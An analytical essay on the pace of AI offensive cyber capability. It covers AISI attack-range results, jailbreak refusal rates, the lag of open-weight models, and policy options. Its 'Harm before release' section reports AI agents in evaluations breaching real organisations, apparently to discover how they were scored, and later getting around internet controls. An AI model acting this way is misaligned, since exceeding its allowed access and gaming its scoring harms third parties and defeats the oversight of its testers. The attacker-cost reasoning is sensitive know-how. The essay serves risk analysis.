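The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated that the tasks models complete 80% of the time in METR's tests were doubling in length every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work. On AISI's own cyber tasks, models were ahead of the earlier trend.

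AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and takes a security professional about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference.

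Success on a long attack can rise sharply when a model becomes slightly more reliable at each step. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². Succeeding 30% of the time requires a *p* of 96.3%, 60% requires 98.4%, and 90% requires 99.7%. This is a rough approximation, because at the 30% success rate it predicts an average of 18 completed steps, while AISI counted 22.

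AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, progress was faster than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026.

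The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated network was small and had no real users, and nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability to solve technical problems, which more money or human guidance could improve, but the results don't set a lower limit on the models' chance of breaking into a company with a competent security team.

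Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes much the same distinction in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

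Even a low success rate could be enough for an attacker, because each attempt is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. If 2% of them succeeded, the attacker would have entered 20 networks at $8,400 each. A criminal group could recover the full $168,000 from a single ransom.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also shows a large improvement, but with clearer limits. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The labels are an imperfect guide to difficulty, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

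Developers' safeguards make these abilities harder to misuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance may be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

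Those safeguards give less protection once a comparable open-weight model appears, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

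### Harm before release

A developer's own systems can cause harm before customers have access to them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation scored the agents.

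Similar failures have happened elsewhere. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have.

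Narayanan and Kapoor could count such tests as deployment and so preserve their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI. But their argument for gradual effects also depends on a long process between a better model and the harm, with many points where people can intervene. At OpenAI that process was a single evaluation, and the harm had ended a week before the company traced it to its own agents.

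A jump in capability would be especially dangerous at this stage. Testers have to decide how to contain a model before they know what it can do, so they rely partly on what earlier models could do. The larger the jump, the less they can infer from those models. Developers also use unreleased models to speed up their research, so they would have a new capability months before anyone else had prepared for it.

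### Governments and armed forces

The AI Futures Project's most striking example of AI use in government is the set of tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that the rates matched what four popular AI models recommended when asked how to set them. The match is weak evidence that the government used AI, because a simple formula could easily occur to both a model and a person. The AI Futures Project notes that the government denied using AI but would not name who had calculated the rates. If a staff member did use a chatbot, a single conversation affected much of world trade.

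The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than *AI 2027* had assumed. Such contracts show that a military wants to use AI but reveal little about how it does so. Militaries have to train soldiers, test weapons and change how units work together, which may take years. The limits on diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore probably apply to most of a military.

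The constraints that slow wide adoption apply much less to a small intelligence or hacking unit. It can adopt a new model as quickly as a criminal group can, and it has far more money and better targets. The pace of this kind of effect depends far more on how many people have to change their work than on the size of the state behind them.

### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the gradual-change view of AI's economic effects but rejects it for AI's dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observes that American growth is average, unemployment is below 5% and even radiologists' jobs and wages are still growing. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, he also thinks that AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not predict, and that past technologies are a poor guide to such risks. He concludes that governments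 may have to take "extraordinary" action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he does not define this precisely, so they offer their own definition. In their view, government action becomes more extraordinary as it does more of the following:

- it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm;
- it puts the burden on people who did not directly cause the harm;
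- it bypasses normal democratic procedures, for instance through emergency powers.

They do not reject all such action, but they think each of these features raises the standard of justification.

Their main objection is how much nonproliferation would require. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. AI has no equivalent, since the basic methods are public and rivals catch up within months. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and paid access, and eventually perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They would have to repeat this for the next powerful technology.

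Narayanan and Kapoor also point to earlier restrictions that look excessive today. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of automated bug-finding is closer to the present problem. For years, free programs have found security flaws on a scale that no human team could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to the systems and could fix what they found. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask whether language models add enough to require extraordinary action. In the December tests, the Astra models turned flaws into working attacks and carried them through a network themselves, which suggests that language models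 do add something important. Bug-finding programs leave that work to a person, and few people have the skill to do it.

The AI Futures Project bases a different objection on a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens: ordinary precautions such as good passwords are enough unless your enemy is Mossad, in which case nothing will save you. The Project thinks a hostile superintelligent AI would be like Mossad, so spam filters and security training would be useless against it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such an AI, so the joke cannot settle that dispute. But it also applies to human attackers. An attack that once needed a skilled team may soon cost a few hundred dollars, which would bring more ordinary criminals closer to what only states could do.

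Neither side's favoured policy fits the July incident well. A ban on selling dangerous models would not have stopped an attack during testing. Strict controls on how companies test models are not very extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, because the harm has already happened and the controls would fall on the organisations that caused it.

A jump in capability makes both restriction and resilience harder. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat any attempt to restrict them, which is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone. The same breakthrough would leave defenders less time, so resilience would help mainly if governments and companies had built it beforehand.

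### How quickly institutions responded

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how fast different institutions can act. The last column of the table shows how much the length of tasks that models can complete would grow from July 2026 to each date if it kept doubling every 4.2 months.

| Measure | Date | Time since the July attack | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August 2026 | 5 weeks | 1.2-fold |
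| Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 11 weeks | 1.5-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | nearly 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| First delayed EU duties for high-risk AI begin | 2 December 2027 | 17 months | 16-fold |
| Remaining delayed EU duties begin | 2 August 2028 | 25 months | about 60-fold |

Governments had begun work on these laws before the July attack, so the table does not measure how long a legislature would take to react. The EU postponed its duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, two weeks after the attack. Its high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices and would not have prevented a break-in during testing. A law written in response to the attack could easily take as long as these laws.

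The fastest measures were the easiest to reverse. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August. In late September, after an agent got around its internet controls, the company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and could resume most testing by 1 October. A short pause can give an organisation time to fix a faulty test environment, but it does little to prepare thousands of other organisations.

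The White House accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. International action is at an even earlier stage. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

### When defenders are the slow adopters

Resilience depends on many organisations changing what they do, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such change to be slow. They want schools, hospitals, power grid operators and small government agencies to use AI to look for their own weaknesses. They admit that this requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for its competence at such work. The slow organisational change that gives people time to adapt in their account of jobs also leaves hospitals exposed to cyberattacks.

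Restricting access to a new model for a few months would help only some defenders. If organisations took up AI defences as fast as American firms have recently adopted AI, at half a percentage point a month, another 2% to 3.5% of them would be ready after a lead of four to seven months. Large software companies can do much more in that time, so early access helps them and the customers who install their updates.

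Many organisations install updates slowly, which matters more as attackers speed up. Suppose organisations fix a newly announced flaw at random times, after an average of τ days, and attackers need *a* days to turn it into a working attack. The share still exposed when the attacks begin is e^(−*a*/τ). If τ is 30 and *a* is 10, this is 72%. If AI reduces *a* to one day, the share rises to 97%. To return to 72%, defenders must speed up by the same factor of ten as the attackers, cutting their average to three days.

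The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new and the necessary tools already exist. This suggests that slow deployment of known defences now holds back security more than a lack of new ones does. A jump in AI capability could help by writing and testing fixes, but someone still has to install them on a hospital scanner that runs old software and cannot be switched off for long. Haigh's advice to take such systems offline is hard to follow if patients need them.

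Defence does not always need wide adoption. A browser maker can fix a flaw once and automatically send the update to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations can also limit the damage from attacks they fail to stop. Canada restored its export-permit system three days after discovering the breach, and the European Commission had restored most of its applications within four weeks. Users whose suppliers update and restore their systems may therefore be protected quickly, while organisations with old equipment and few technical staff remain exposed for years.

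Biological attacks would be much harder to recover from than cyberattacks, because there is no equivalent of restoring a computer from a backup. But AI alone would not be enough to carry one out, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully and that governments track access to dangerous materials. These measures depend on far fewer organisations than cybersecurity does, and governments could introduce them before AI models become good enough to help with the laboratory work.
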